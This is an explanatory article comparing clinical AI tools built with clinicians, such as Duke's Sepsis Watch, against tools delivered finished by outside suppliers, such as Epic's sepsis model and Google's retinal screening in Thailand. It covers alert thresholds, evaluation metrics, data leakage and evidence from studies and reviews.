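# Building AI tools with scientists and clinicians, or delivering them from outside

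## What co-development and external delivery mean

Hospitals and laboratories use artificial intelligence (AI) tools to read scans, draft notes, sort microscope images and warn staff about patients who are getting worse. Sometimes the nurses, doctors or scientists who will use a tool help to make it, and sometimes a company or a distant research group delivers it finished. Sepsis alerts are made both ways. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early antibiotics and fluids lower the risk of death, so hospitals want software that detects sepsis sooner.

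Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, built its own sepsis alert, Sepsis Watch. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, 2020) describes how. Frontline clinicians proposed the project in October 2015, and a group of them decided which signs, over which time windows, would count as sepsis. Because an earlier alert system had worn out the ward staff, they chose to send the alerts to the rapid response team's nurses, who move around the hospital to help with deteriorating patients. Over repeated meetings with these nurses, interface designers turned a plain dashboard into an interactive work list on a tablet. The team based the alert threshold on the nurse's workload, agreeing that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. Clinical leaders checked 50 flagged cases before they accepted the setting. The alert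 went live in November 2018, after more than two years and about 8,000 staff hours.

Epic Systems sells electronic health record (EHR) software, in which hospitals keep patient notes, orders and results, and supplies a sepsis model within it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the revised version by August 2025. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and a high enough score sets off an alert. Epic chose what the model should predict and from which data, and hospitals did not always agree with the choice. For the first version, Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which a researcher quoted in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* called imprecise and not clinically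 meaningful.

Co-development, Duke's approach, means building a tool jointly with its future users, who help shape the problem, data, thresholds and interface during development. External delivery, Epic's approach, means building a tool away from its users and handing it over finished, as a product, a model or a set of results. The same tool can be co-developed in one place and externally delivered to another. Duke licensed its Sepsis Watch model to a company, and *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the model in the emergency departments of another system, Summa Health, where it was an outside tool.

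### The range between the two routes

Most tools fall somewhere between these poles. The table sets out who usually makes the decisions; contracts and local habits shift the details.

| Route | Problem | Data | Threshold | Interface | Who can change it later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished product, used as supplied | Supplier | Supplier | Hospital, often starting from the supplier's suggestion | Supplier | Supplier; the hospital can move the threshold or switch the tool off |
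| Product tuned at the site | Supplier | Supplier picks the inputs; the hospital's past records adjust the model | Hospital | Mostly supplier | Supplier for the design; hospital for the tuning |
| Joint work by a company and an institution | Both | Institution's records | Both | Company's engineers with the institution's staff | Whoever the contract names |
| Tool built wholly in-house | Institution | Institution | Institution | Institution, with its users | Institution, while it keeps the staff |
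| Tool a clinician makes with a coding agent | Clinician | Whatever the clinician may lawfully use | Clinician, or the agent by default | Clinician, through the agent | Clinician |

A hospital that uses a sepsis model as supplied still has one important decision to make, which is the score that triggers an alert. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran Epic's revised model without tuning at three hospitals around Boston. Epic recommended an alert score of 25 for a first evaluation and left the final choice to each health system. The appropriate score differs between hospitals. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

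Those four systems had tuned the model on their own past patients. This is a form of local adaptation, which means retraining, prompting, tuning or redesigning parts of an outside tool for one site. Some of the Epic model's limits remained after tuning. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, and under that rule, 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan had no usable score before the illness began.

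*Academic Medical Centers Partner with Industry for Co-Development of Clinical AI* (Athni, 2026) describes joint work in which the hospital provides patient data, clinicians' knowledge and a place to test, and the company provides models, computing and engineers. A hospital that buys the resulting tool afterwards is getting it through external delivery.

A committee of nurses, physicians and administrators at Duke approves every change. A new version released within three months of launch added longer comment fields and a flag for treatments that a doctor had ordered but nobody had yet given.

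Coding agents have recently added a route that hardly existed before. These agents are software based on language models that can write, run and correct programs from plain-language instructions. In *Vibe coding for clinicians*, Ong, Livingstone and colleagues (2026) describe an eye clinic's calculator for the number of weeks since a patient's last injection, which took less than fifteen minutes to make. They also call such work "co-development", but they mean development with the language model. Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, went further and had an agent build diagnostic models. The clinician states a goal and checks the agent's written version of it. The agent then picks the model design and training method, and tests one change after another.

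Clinicians can lose control of the threshold at which a tool flags a case. For a model that looks for collapsed lungs, the agent's user guide sets a default that favours few false alarms and catches about 60% of cases. The reason given is that a missed case does more harm than a false alarm, but that is a reason to catch more cases and accept more false alarms. Clinicians can correct the default if they read the guide closely, but otherwise they accept a medical judgement that no doctor made.

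### Design time and use time

Writers on both co-development and external delivery recommend a "human in the loop", but they do not all mean the same thing by it. *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (2026) applies the phrase to human judgement in both the development and the operation of a system. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) criticises current practice for focusing mostly on live operation and proposes extending the loop back to requirements and design. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, consider only live operation and distinguish two causal roles a person can have. In one, the system produces no decision without the person. In the other, the person can stop or alter a decision that would otherwise go through.

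Broadly, a human in the loop is a person who can change what an AI system does or what happens as a result. During design, that person changes what the tool looks for, what it learns from, and when it triggers. During use, the person decides what to do about a particular output.

Staff can help develop a tool, check its output in use, do both, or do neither. Nurses and doctors helped shape Sepsis Watch, and no patient goes on its treatment list until the attending physician has reviewed the case and agreed. A ward doctor who gets an Epic alert also decides whether to treat, but may have had no part in making the model. A clinic's staff could help design a program that books follow-up scans and then let it run with nobody checking the bookings. A hospital could also buy such a program finished and let it run unchecked.

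Setting a threshold can count as either development or supervision. Baum and Laux treat limits that people set in advance as a form of live control, provided those people can watch the results and revise the limits. On that view, a hospital that resets its alert score every few months is supervising the tool, although Duke's team did the same job before launch. In comparing co-development with external delivery, the timing matters less than whether users can change the threshold at all.

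### Measuring whether an alert is right

Suppose a hospital tries a sepsis alert on 1,000 patients, 70 of whom have sepsis. At the chosen threshold, the alert fires for 168 patients, and 42 of them have sepsis. Its sensitivity, the share of sepsis patients it catches, is 42 out of 70, or 60%. Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, is 42 out of 168, or 25%. These figures are invented but realistic. At Oregon Health & Science University, Wong and colleagues found a PPV of 26% at the same sensitivity.

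Now the hospital lowers the threshold. The alert catches 56 of the 70 patients with sepsis, but it fires 336 times and only one alert in six is right. The model hasn't changed, so a PPV means little without the sensitivity at the same threshold. PPV also depends on how common the illness is, as *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* notes of predictive values in general. At a hospital where 22 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, the alert's PPV at its original threshold would drop from 25% to about 9% if it still caught 60% of the ill and wrongly flagged the same share of the well.

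AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank ill patients above well ones, and it doesn't depend on the threshold. Pairing each of the 70 ill patients with each of the 930 well ones gives 65,100 pairs. An AUROC of 0.83 means that the ill patient has the higher score in about 54,000 of them. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

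Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes. If the model's risk estimates for the 1,000 patients average 14%, it predicts 140 cases where there are 70, so it is poorly calibrated even if it ranks every ill patient above every well one. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged but make even patients at extreme risk seem safe.

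They also argue that the threshold is a medical choice, not a statistical one. Their example is a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Choosing advanced surgery at a 10% risk means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%. Whoever sets the threshold makes that trade-off, which is much of why it matters whether the number comes from a supplier, a hospital committee or an agent's default.

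Data leakage makes all these measures look better than they should. It occurs when the training or test data contain information that would not be available when the prediction is needed. Suppose doctors had already started antibiotics for 40 of the 70 ill patients because they suspected sepsis. A model that uses antibiotic orders will rank those 40 near the top and score well, but the doctors will learn nothing new from its alerts about them. Epic's first model took antibiotics as an input, and Wong and colleagues list this among the likely reasons for its poor results elsewhere. Involving clinicians in the design did not keep such inputs out of Duke's model. Its clinicians and engineers deliberately included antibiotics, and blood tests that doctors order when they suspect sepsis, because these inputs improved the model's measured performance.

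Two kinds of test guard against overestimating a model's performance. External validation tests the model on data from a place or time not used to build it. Shadow mode, or silent evaluation, runs the tool on live cases and records its output without showing it to users. Duke did this for three months, but let clinical leaders see the output and told them to intervene if a patient needed immediate help.

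### Why a better result does not credit the route

Wong and colleagues note that the AUROC of Epic's revised model, between 0.82 and 0.92 across their four systems, is generally lower than the published figures for several leading sepsis models, including Sepsis Watch. The tools differ in too many other ways for this gap to show that co-development works better.

The two evaluations used different definitions of sepsis and covered different patients. Duke used a definition in line with a federal quality measure, and its pilot covered adults in one emergency department. Wong and colleagues used Sepsis-3, a consensus definition based on suspected infection and worsening organ function, and followed patients through the whole hospital stay. Both differences can affect a model's measured performance. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, a locally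 trained vendor model reached an AUROC of 0.89 on the definition used to train it and did less well on others. It also ranked patients by risk most accurately in the emergency department and least accurately in intensive care, where nearly everyone is at high risk.

The scoring method can matter even more. Tuttle and colleagues evaluated one model on the same patients in two ways. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they judged the predictions hour by hour, as a clinician sees them. That gap is wider than the range across the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study.

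The Duke and Epic cases also differ in their staffing and evaluators. Duke gave its alerts to specially trained nurses who telephoned the emergency doctors, so any benefit to patients could come from the phone call as much as from the model. Several people who wrote the Duke paper are also named inventors of Sepsis Watch, whereas hospital researchers outside Epic tested Epic's model. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* warns that a good score on a hospital's own data may only mean that the model has learned patterns specific to that hospital.

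Wong and colleagues made the cleanest comparison in this group by running two versions of Epic's model on the same patients. The new version did better at every site. But Epic had changed the type of model and corrected earlier faults, and each hospital had tuned the new version locally, so nobody can tell how much the tuning contributed. The study also doesn't compare co-development with external delivery, because both versions came from outside the hospitals.

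To attribute a tool's success to co-development or external delivery, a study would need two teams building for the same task in the same hospital, one working with the users and one without them, and a third party to judge the results. Zhao and colleagues did not compare their clinician-led models with a conventional development team's, and they doubt that a control group would be easy to find because about 90% of programmers now use coding agents at work every week.

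## The case for building tools with the experts who will use them

Supporters of co-development begin with the claim that experts know a great deal about their work that nobody has written down and that is hard to pass on. Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave such knowledge its usual name, "sticky information", in *Sticky Information and the Locus of Problem Solving* (1994). He defined stickiness as the cost of moving a piece of information somewhere else in a form the receiver can use. That cost depends on both the sender and the receiver. A nurse may find it hard to put a habit into words, and an engineer may know too little about wards to use the explanation.

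Von Hippel concluded that people tend to solve a problem wherever most of the sticky knowledge is held. If two parties each hold some, as clinicians and engineers do, the work passes back and forth: the engineer builds something, the clinician tries it and objects, and the engineer builds it again. He also noted that the parties can avoid this by dividing the problem into pieces that each can solve alone, or by investing in making the knowledge easier to transfer. A supplier of finished tools in effect assumes that one of these will work.

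Experts also struggle to specify a tool before they have seen a version of it. *Developer Insights into Designing AI-Based Computer Perception Tools* (Guhan, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 developers of tools that infer a patient's mental or behavioural state from sensors such as cameras and phones. One developer said that physicians tend to ask for very high accuracy but, in the developer's experience, adopt a tool that saves time and fits their routine, even if it does the job slightly worse than a person. "Those are not things that physicians often articulate," the developer added. This is one person's impression from 2023, but if it is right, a list of requirements collected in advance will contain the wrong ones.

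Experts can convey some of their knowledge in writing, but this takes effort, and even long explanations may pass on little of their skill. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues, 2020), three retina specialists labelled 499 cases from photographs of the back of the eye. Working alone, they agreed on 329. They debated the other 170 in writing, taking turns for up to 15 rounds per image, and gave reasons as specific as the need to switch on a dark-red filter to see new blood vessels around the optic disc. Ten less specialised eye professionals then trained on some of the difficult images. Those who read the specialists' discussions understood the correct diagnoses better than those who saw only their own results, but their accuracy on new images rose significantly for just one of four diseases. Ten people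 are too few to rule out smaller gains.

*Clinicians must participate in the development of multimodal AI* (Banerji, Shah and colleagues, 2025) makes the clinical version of the argument by going through the stages of building a model that combines several kinds of data, such as scans, blood tests and notes. Developers working with tissue slides often filter out the white areas to save computing, which makes sense when the target is a darkly stained tumour. But in fatty liver disease, the white areas include the fat cells that matter. The filter runs without an error message in both cases, so the developer needs someone who knows what the white areas are.

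Banerji and colleagues' other main example concerns missing data. Suppose two patients have lost weight. One has recently taken up exercise and needs only a conversation, while the other has cancer and goes through blood tests, a scan, a biopsy and a genetic test. A developer who looks for complete records will drop the first patient, and the model will then learn from a population much sicker than the patients who come to the clinic. Clinicians see this problem at once because they order the tests.

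These examples come from an opinion article, and nobody measured how often such mistakes happen or how many a clinician prevents. A consultant pathologist could also explain fat cells in an afternoon, without being involved throughout development. The argument for involving experts throughout is strongest when developers don't know there is a question to ask. It applies equally to laboratories, where staff know which odd readings come from the instrument.

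### Google's retinal model in Thai clinics

The best-known case of such a gap involves Google's model for detecting diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes. Early treatment can save a patient's sight, but in the late 2010s Thailand had only about 200 retinal specialists for about 4.5 million patients with diabetes. Nurses in local clinics photographed patients' eyes and emailed the normal-looking images to a specialist in batches covering several weeks, then usually waited another week or two for an answer. The model detected the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes.

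For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that were trying the system. The developers had trained it on high-quality images and set it to reject any photograph below a quality threshold. The nurses worked quickly, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images. Slow internet connections also caused trouble because the model could grade an image only after it reached a remote server. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

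The developers' quality threshold was meant to prevent wrong grades, and it was reasonable in principle. A model that guesses at a blurred photograph may miss disease, so referring the patient to a specialist seems safer. But a patient whose image was rejected got no grade and had to travel to another clinic on another day, which is hard for someone without a car or paid leave. Nurses who could see nothing wrong in a rejected image thought many of these trips were pointless, and some lost time trying to retake or edit the photograph.

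*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how, after eight months of visits, the team amended the study's rules without needing to change the model. Eye specialists would now review an ungradable image together with the patient's records, and patients would no longer get an automatic referral.

The visits also revealed uses for the system that accuracy figures would not show. Many nurses could spot an abnormal eye but could not judge how severe the disease was, and they hoped to learn from the system's grades. When senior doctors dismissed their readings ("They don't believe us," one nurse said), several wanted the system's output as backing.

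Supporters of co-development often cite this study, but it doesn't compare Google's tool with a co-developed one. It supports the more modest conclusion that someone should observe the clinical work before a tool is widely adopted. Google did this as an outside company, and its tool stayed in use. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, evaluated the system within Thailand's screening programme. It caught 91% of cases of sight-threatening disease, compared with 85% for retina specialists, with about the same rate of false alarms. The tool had screened more than 200,000 patients around the world by the time Google published *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*. Involving clinicians early might have avoided the period in which a fifth of the images produced no result.

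### The method, step by step

Designers who build with users start by watching the work. Qian Yang, Aaron Steinfeld and John Zimmerman, researchers in human-computer interaction, observed teams that decide which patients should get an implanted heart pump. Clinicians usually have to open a decision support tool and ask it a question, but these teams made their decisions in meetings, over slides. *Unremarkable AI* (2019) describes a tool that prepares the slides automatically and places a machine prognosis discreetly among the other facts. In a field evaluation, the clinicians' responses suggested that they would be more likely to encounter and accept this tool than a conventional one. The evaluation did not test whether the tool improved their choice of patients.

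Observing how people work can also change a team's understanding of the problem. The World Medical Association's *Best Practices in Medical AI Development* (2025) describes a case in which the problem seemed to be poor communication between hospital doctors and other physicians. Closer inspection traced it to how the hospital discharged patients. Staff began booking follow-up appointments before patients left, after which 93% of patients attended and readmissions fell by 12%. The example comes from webinar notes that give no study design, so the figures deserve little weight. But it shows why designers observe the work early. A team that had gone straight to building a messaging tool would have solved the wrong problem, and booking the appointments may have needed no AI.

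Next the team agrees on the label, the answer the model learns to reproduce for each training case. This can take long negotiation, as the retina specialists' 170 disagreements suggest. Pathologists also differ over how to grade tumours, especially in the middle grades. Even an agreed label may later stop matching good practice. Banerji and colleagues cite an estimate that half of clinical guidelines are out of date within 5.8 years.

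Prototypes let users react to something concrete. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (2019), by Carrie Cai and colleagues at Google, describes a prototype for pathologists that searched for past tissue images similar to a new patient's. Two images can look alike in ways that have no bearing on the diagnosis, and the kind of similarity a pathologist wants changes from case to case. Cai's team therefore added controls that let pathologists specify which kind of similarity mattered. In two evaluations, pathologists found more useful images with the controls, trusted the system more and preferred it to a conventional interface. They also used the controls in a way the designers had not intended, to test the algorithm and work out whether a mistake was the algorithm's or their own. Their diagnoses were no less accurate, but the study did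 not show that they were more accurate.

Prototypes used to be expensive, which limited how often a team could repeat this cycle. Coding agents have made prototypes of simple tools much cheaper.

The team then runs the tool in shadow mode on live cases. Engineers check that the data arrive in time and count how many alerts each shift would have received, while clinicians read the charts of patients whom the tool flagged or missed. A shadow run in Thailand would have revealed the rejected images before any patient made an extra journey, though it probably would not have revealed that the nurses wanted to be believed. The alert counts also help the team set the threshold together with the people who will answer the alerts.

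Training covers how a model behaves as well as how to operate it. In a second study, *Hello AI* (2019), Cai and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after they used an assistant for diagnosing prostate cancer. Besides reasons for individual results, the pathologists asked about the model's known strengths and weaknesses, what its makers had optimised it for, and how its judgement compared with a person's.

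Once the tool is in use, somebody has to notice when patients or treatments have changed enough to make it unreliable. Banerji and colleagues point out that the statistician needs two numbers from the clinic to work out how many cases to collect: how large a change to expect and how bad it would be to miss it. For example, a pathologist may have noticed that biopsies contain about 10% more immune cells since a new treatment came in. Missing a change in the number of tumour deposits matters far more than missing one in vitamin D levels among healthy people. Clinicians can also judge whether a small loss of accuracy justifies switching the tool off while the engineers retrain it.

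Few projects go through all these steps. In *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rambach, Gleim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies, found in searches up to February 2026, in which clinical staff helped develop or test a tool. In six, clinicians helped choose the variables used to train the model. In nine, their involvement exposed mismatches between the engineers' assumptions and clinical reasoning, so the teams revised the design. Clinicians also pointed out incomplete records and unreliable coding, which a developer could easily mistake for facts about patients.

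Rambach and colleagues also describe how involvement can go wrong. The most common complaint was lack of time. Staff may attend workshops without any power over the decisions, or developers may use their feedback to justify choices already made. One team ran separate sessions for nurses and physicians so that rank would not determine what people said, but few studies reported a similar precaution. Most teams did not discuss fairness or bias with the clinicians. Many of the studies stopped at a prototype, a small sample or a single site, so they show that users change designs but provide little evidence on whether the changes help patients.

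### How Duke made Sepsis Watch

Duke's team could learn from a recent failure. The hospital's previous alert had fired more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of its notifications. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes what the team did differently. Most of its authors helped make the tool, so this is an insider's account, but it also draws on 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation by an anthropologist with separate funding.

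The group included nurses, physicians from several specialties, statisticians, data engineers and interface designers. Its clinical lead had spent years reviewing sepsis cases for a federal quality measure and discussing treatment failures with colleagues around the hospital. Two rapid response nurses commented on successive versions of the screen. Two emergency physicians and the emergency department's nursing director joined once it became clear the pilot would run there.

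The clinicians' largest contribution was to extend the task beyond detecting sepsis early. An outside team would naturally have built a prediction model for early detection and stopped there. Duke's physicians thought that most failures came after detection, because staff did not follow through. The federal measure requires dozens of steps within six hours of detection. "Think beyond detection" became a guiding principle, and the team devoted most of the software's functions to tracking whether each patient had received each part of the treatment.

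Sending the alerts to the rapid response nurses also took local knowledge. The obvious design for a hospital with electronic records, a pop-up on the treating doctor's screen, had already failed. A supplier could have thought of using the nurses, but it would have needed to know about the earlier alert, know that these nurses existed and had some capacity, and persuade the nursing leadership to lend them. Arranging this with the leadership took a meeting with the chief nursing officer and a month of planning with nurses across the hospital.

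Duke's team also chose not to explain the model's scores, though many researchers held that doctors would trust a model only if it could explain its output. The team reasoned that experts often disagree about who has sepsis and that the recommended treatment is the same whatever the cause. Instead it wrote a one-page sheet, modelled on a drug label, that set out what the model was for, how it had performed and where not to use it. The team registered a clinical trial in advance and set up an outside safety board, and the clinicians discussed switching the system off if it missed their targets. It is hard to say whether a supplier would also have left the scores unexplained, since a supplier has to win over doctors who don't know its staff.

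Not everything the team did required local knowledge. The team chose the emergency department because more than 40% of sepsis cases emerged there, on average about two hours after the patient arrived at the hospital. Any competent analyst with access to the records could have found that. The in-house team also still depended on a supplier. It joined weekly calls with the maker of the hospital's record system for six months, until both sides agreed that the model needed more computing power than that system could provide.

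The nurses' work made the tool function. The model scored patients every hour and showed those above 60% risk as red cards on the tablet. Only about one in five of these alerts was correct, but the nurse had to telephone a busy emergency physician about each one, so most of these calls concerned a patient who did not have sepsis. Nurses soon began to open the patient's full record before calling, so that they could give the whole clinical picture and answer questions. They also made an effort to be tactful with the physicians. Over time they became skilled at judging from a screen whether a patient they had never met might have sepsis, which nurses usually do at the bedside.

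Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who co-wrote the Duke paper, and Elizabeth Watkins studied the same project in *Repairing Innovation* (2020). They call this kind of effort repair work. A new tool disrupts the usual relations between nurses and doctors, and somebody has to repair them before the tool can be useful. This work is easy to overlook because it isn't part of the software. If another hospital installs Sepsis Watch without nurses who do this work, it gets only the scores.

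This case also counts somewhat against the simple version of the argument for co-development. The design team included nurses but did not foresee that nurses would need to read the chart before calling. Probably nobody knew this until the calls began. Many emergency physicians were unaware of the project in its first weeks, despite presentations at several faculty meetings. The anthropological work suggests that staff may have trusted the model too much at first and adjusted with experience. If some of the necessary knowledge emerges only during use, involving users before launch is not enough, and the speed of later revision matters as much.

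Duke was well placed for that. Nurses' first comments reached the governing committee after a month and led to several workflow changes. The developers kept a 55-inch monitor in their office showing the live system, on the principle that whoever builds a tool is responsible for it. An outside supplier that visited often and revised quickly might have learned the same things, and the Duke case can't rule that out because it covers only one tool at one hospital.

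### How rare the practice is

Sepsis Watch and the AI Consult assistant, which the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health refined with its own clinicians, are well-known cases of co-development, but the practice may be less common than they suggest. Banerji and colleagues report that only 22% of studies that sought clinicians' input involved them throughout development, while 82% involved them specifically in deployment. Both figures come from *Inclusion of Clinicians in the Development and Evaluation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (Tulk Jesso, Kelliher and colleagues, 2022) and are less reliable than they appear.

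Tulk Jesso and colleagues searched for articles published from 2015 to 2021 and narrowed nearly 7,800 records to 45. The 22% is a share of only the 24 articles in which a team reported on a working tool it had made. Five of the 24 teams consulted users three or more times, which Tulk Jesso and colleagues count as consulting them throughout the design process. Seven others consulted users at least twice, and 12 reported feedback only after the design was complete. Five of 24 is 21%, not 22%, and the other 19 teams make up 79%, not 82%. Those 19 consulted clinicians "at later stages in the design cycle", which is not the same as after deployment, and many of the tools in the review had never reached a hospital.

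The 21% figure could be too high or too low. The review excluded articles with no user feedback, so the share across all clinical AI projects of the time was probably lower. But the reviewers could count only what authors reported, and they could not consistently tell whether clinicians belonged to the design teams, so they might have missed even a doctor who led a project from start to finish.

How well the tools worked in Thailand and at Duke depended on nurses' work, yet only four of the 24 tools in the review were meant specifically for nurses, against 15 for physicians. The imbalance seems to have lasted, since four years later Rambach and colleagues found that nearly all of the 37 studies they reviewed involved physicians and fewer involved nurses. Only eight of the 37 explicitly described their work as co-design, co-creation or participatory design, and in several of the others, involvement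 consisted mainly of interviews or usability tests. Rambach and colleagues did not count how many teams involved clinicians from beginning to end, so the two reviews don't show whether that practice has become more common since 2021.

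## The case for building tools outside and handing them over

Many health-system leaders think making software is not a hospital's job. Wicklund (2026), in *AI Is Everywhere in Healthcare*, quotes Scott Arnold, who runs digital technology at Tampa General Hospital: "We're not a software company or a technology company." According to TechTarget's *Survey* (2026), health care providers and insurers increasingly buy AI instead of building it. Even Mount Sinai in New York, which has a long history of in-house development, plans to build only a third of its new AI tools, get another third through its Epic record system, and get the rest from other suppliers.

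### Scale and pooled data

A supplier with many customers can learn from more patients than any one hospital treats, which matters most for rare conditions. If a disease affects one admission in 10,000, a hospital with 30,000 admissions a year will see three cases, but a supplier that can use the records of 200 such hospitals will have 600. Those records will also come from different scanners, laboratories and patient populations, so a model trained on them is less likely to depend on one hospital's peculiarities.

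A supplier can also spread the work of building a tool over many customers. Duke spent about 8,000 staff hours on its sepsis alert. If a supplier needed ten times as many for a similar product and sold it to 731 hospitals, the number that use Epic's revised model, the work would come to about 110 hours per hospital. The supplier can spread later testing and security fixes in the same way, though each hospital must still install the tool and choose a threshold.

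Small hospitals have the most to gain from tools built outside. At a panel covered in Fierce Healthcare's *Providers, vendors building health AI have 'shared responsibility' to ensure safe adoption* (2024), Sonya Makhni of the Mayo Clinic Platform, which works with AI developers, said health systems often tell her they have no data scientist to warn them what to look out for. She thought the developer should often do this job while the hospital learns what to ask. Tommy Ibrahim of Sanford Health told Wicklund that his system builds some tools successfully but lacks the resources to meet demand.

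In the same article, Barry Stein of Hartford HealthCare argued for building, saying that a hospital with the time and skill can fit a solution to its own circumstances. Pooling data doesn't remove the need for this, since the hospitals that tested Epic's revised model needed very different alert scores to catch the same share of sepsis cases. Pooling also doesn't correct a badly chosen target. Epic's first model defined sepsis by billing codes, and adding codes from more hospitals would have repeated the mistake on a larger scale.

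A hospital that buys a tool still has to decide what it needs. In *AI regrets?*, from Becker's Hospital Review, technology leaders describe health systems that bought early and ended up with redundant or ineffective tools. Muhammad Siddiqui, the chief information officer of Reid Health in Indiana, said his organisation had pursued interesting ideas before fully defining the problem. It now starts from the operational need and consults clinicians early.

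Hospitals that build a tool with their own staff can also get the benefits of scale. *When does it make sense to build software instead of buy?* (Hughes, 2026) describes a decision support tool for cancer treatment that NYU Langone Health and the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute made and are now selling to other health systems. The benefits of scale are therefore a reason to share tools widely, but not to keep clinicians out of the design. However, a hospital with no engineers can't build its own tool and would usually have none without a finished product, so the case for external delivery there is very strong.

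### General models that overtake custom tools

A hospital that spends two years building a custom tool may find at the end that a general-purpose model does the job better. These models are also quickly getting cheaper to use. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about five to ten each year, and in September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated a factor of 13. At the higher rate, a model that was too expensive when the project began would cost about 1/170 as much two years later, and a team that had designed its tool around a weaker, cheaper model would have compromised unnecessarily.

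Researchers have the same trouble keeping up. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old at publication, and 35 of the studies included a model family that already had a successor. Iacono picked the studies by hand, so the figures don't describe the whole field. To show what a successor can change, he cites OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 scored 11 points higher than GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers.

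New models do not improve at everything, however. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) separately scores the mental-health conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's general test of health advice. In each of three leading model families, the newest release did worse than its predecessor, clearly in two and marginally in the third. A mental-health clinic that upgraded automatically could have ended up with a worse tool for its patients.

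Medical language models are an example of specialised tools falling behind general ones. Their makers usually take an existing general model and train it further on medical text. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), two medical models scored about 17% and 20% higher than the general models they started from, but Qwen3-8B, a general model with no medical tuning, had the best average in the comparison. *BRIDGE* (2025), which tested models on text from real clinical practice, found that most medical versions did worse than general ones. It attributes this partly to outdated starting models and partly to training on journal articles instead of patient records.

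Giving a model source material can also replace some of the extra training. *MedMeta* (2026) compared how well Google's general model Gemma and its medical version, MedGemma, wrote the conclusions of meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. MedGemma did better from memory, but the two models did not differ significantly when both had the source material. The evidence is less clear for models that read images. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialist models often did better than general models on the kinds of image they had trained on, but lightly adapting a general model often changed that result.

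Comparisons of finished products disagree sharply. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, Freudenberg, Knitza and colleagues (2026) gave 20 invented breast cancer cases to ChatGPT-5 Thinking and two specialised systems. The specialised systems were OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' questions from the medical literature, and Prof. Valmed, an EU-certified medical device from Germany. Seven breast cancer specialists rated the treatment plans without knowing which system had written them. They ranked ChatGPT first in 135 of 140 ratings and gave it an average of 4.4 out of 5 for safety, against 2.9 for OpenEvidence and 2.6 for Prof. Valmed.

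Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone also found that general models outperformed OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, an assistant built on a widely used medical reference. According to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), peer reviewers objected that the general models might have seen the benchmark answers in training, so Oermann's team added 100 questions based on real physicians' queries and had doctors grade the answers. OpenEvidence called for a retraction, alleging that the researchers had wanted access to its system to build a competitor and had written the paper after the company refused. Oermann stands by the study and its disclosures.

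Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, got the opposite result. They asked 149 physicians to compare answers to questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence. On accuracy, OpenEvidence won 25 percentage points more often than it lost, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5 lost 21 points more often than it won. OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians, only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors it contacted finished, and the questions came from its own users. These facts don't prove bias, and the researchers had no affiliation with the company. OpenEvidence also led on HealthBench questions and among doctors who had no account with it.

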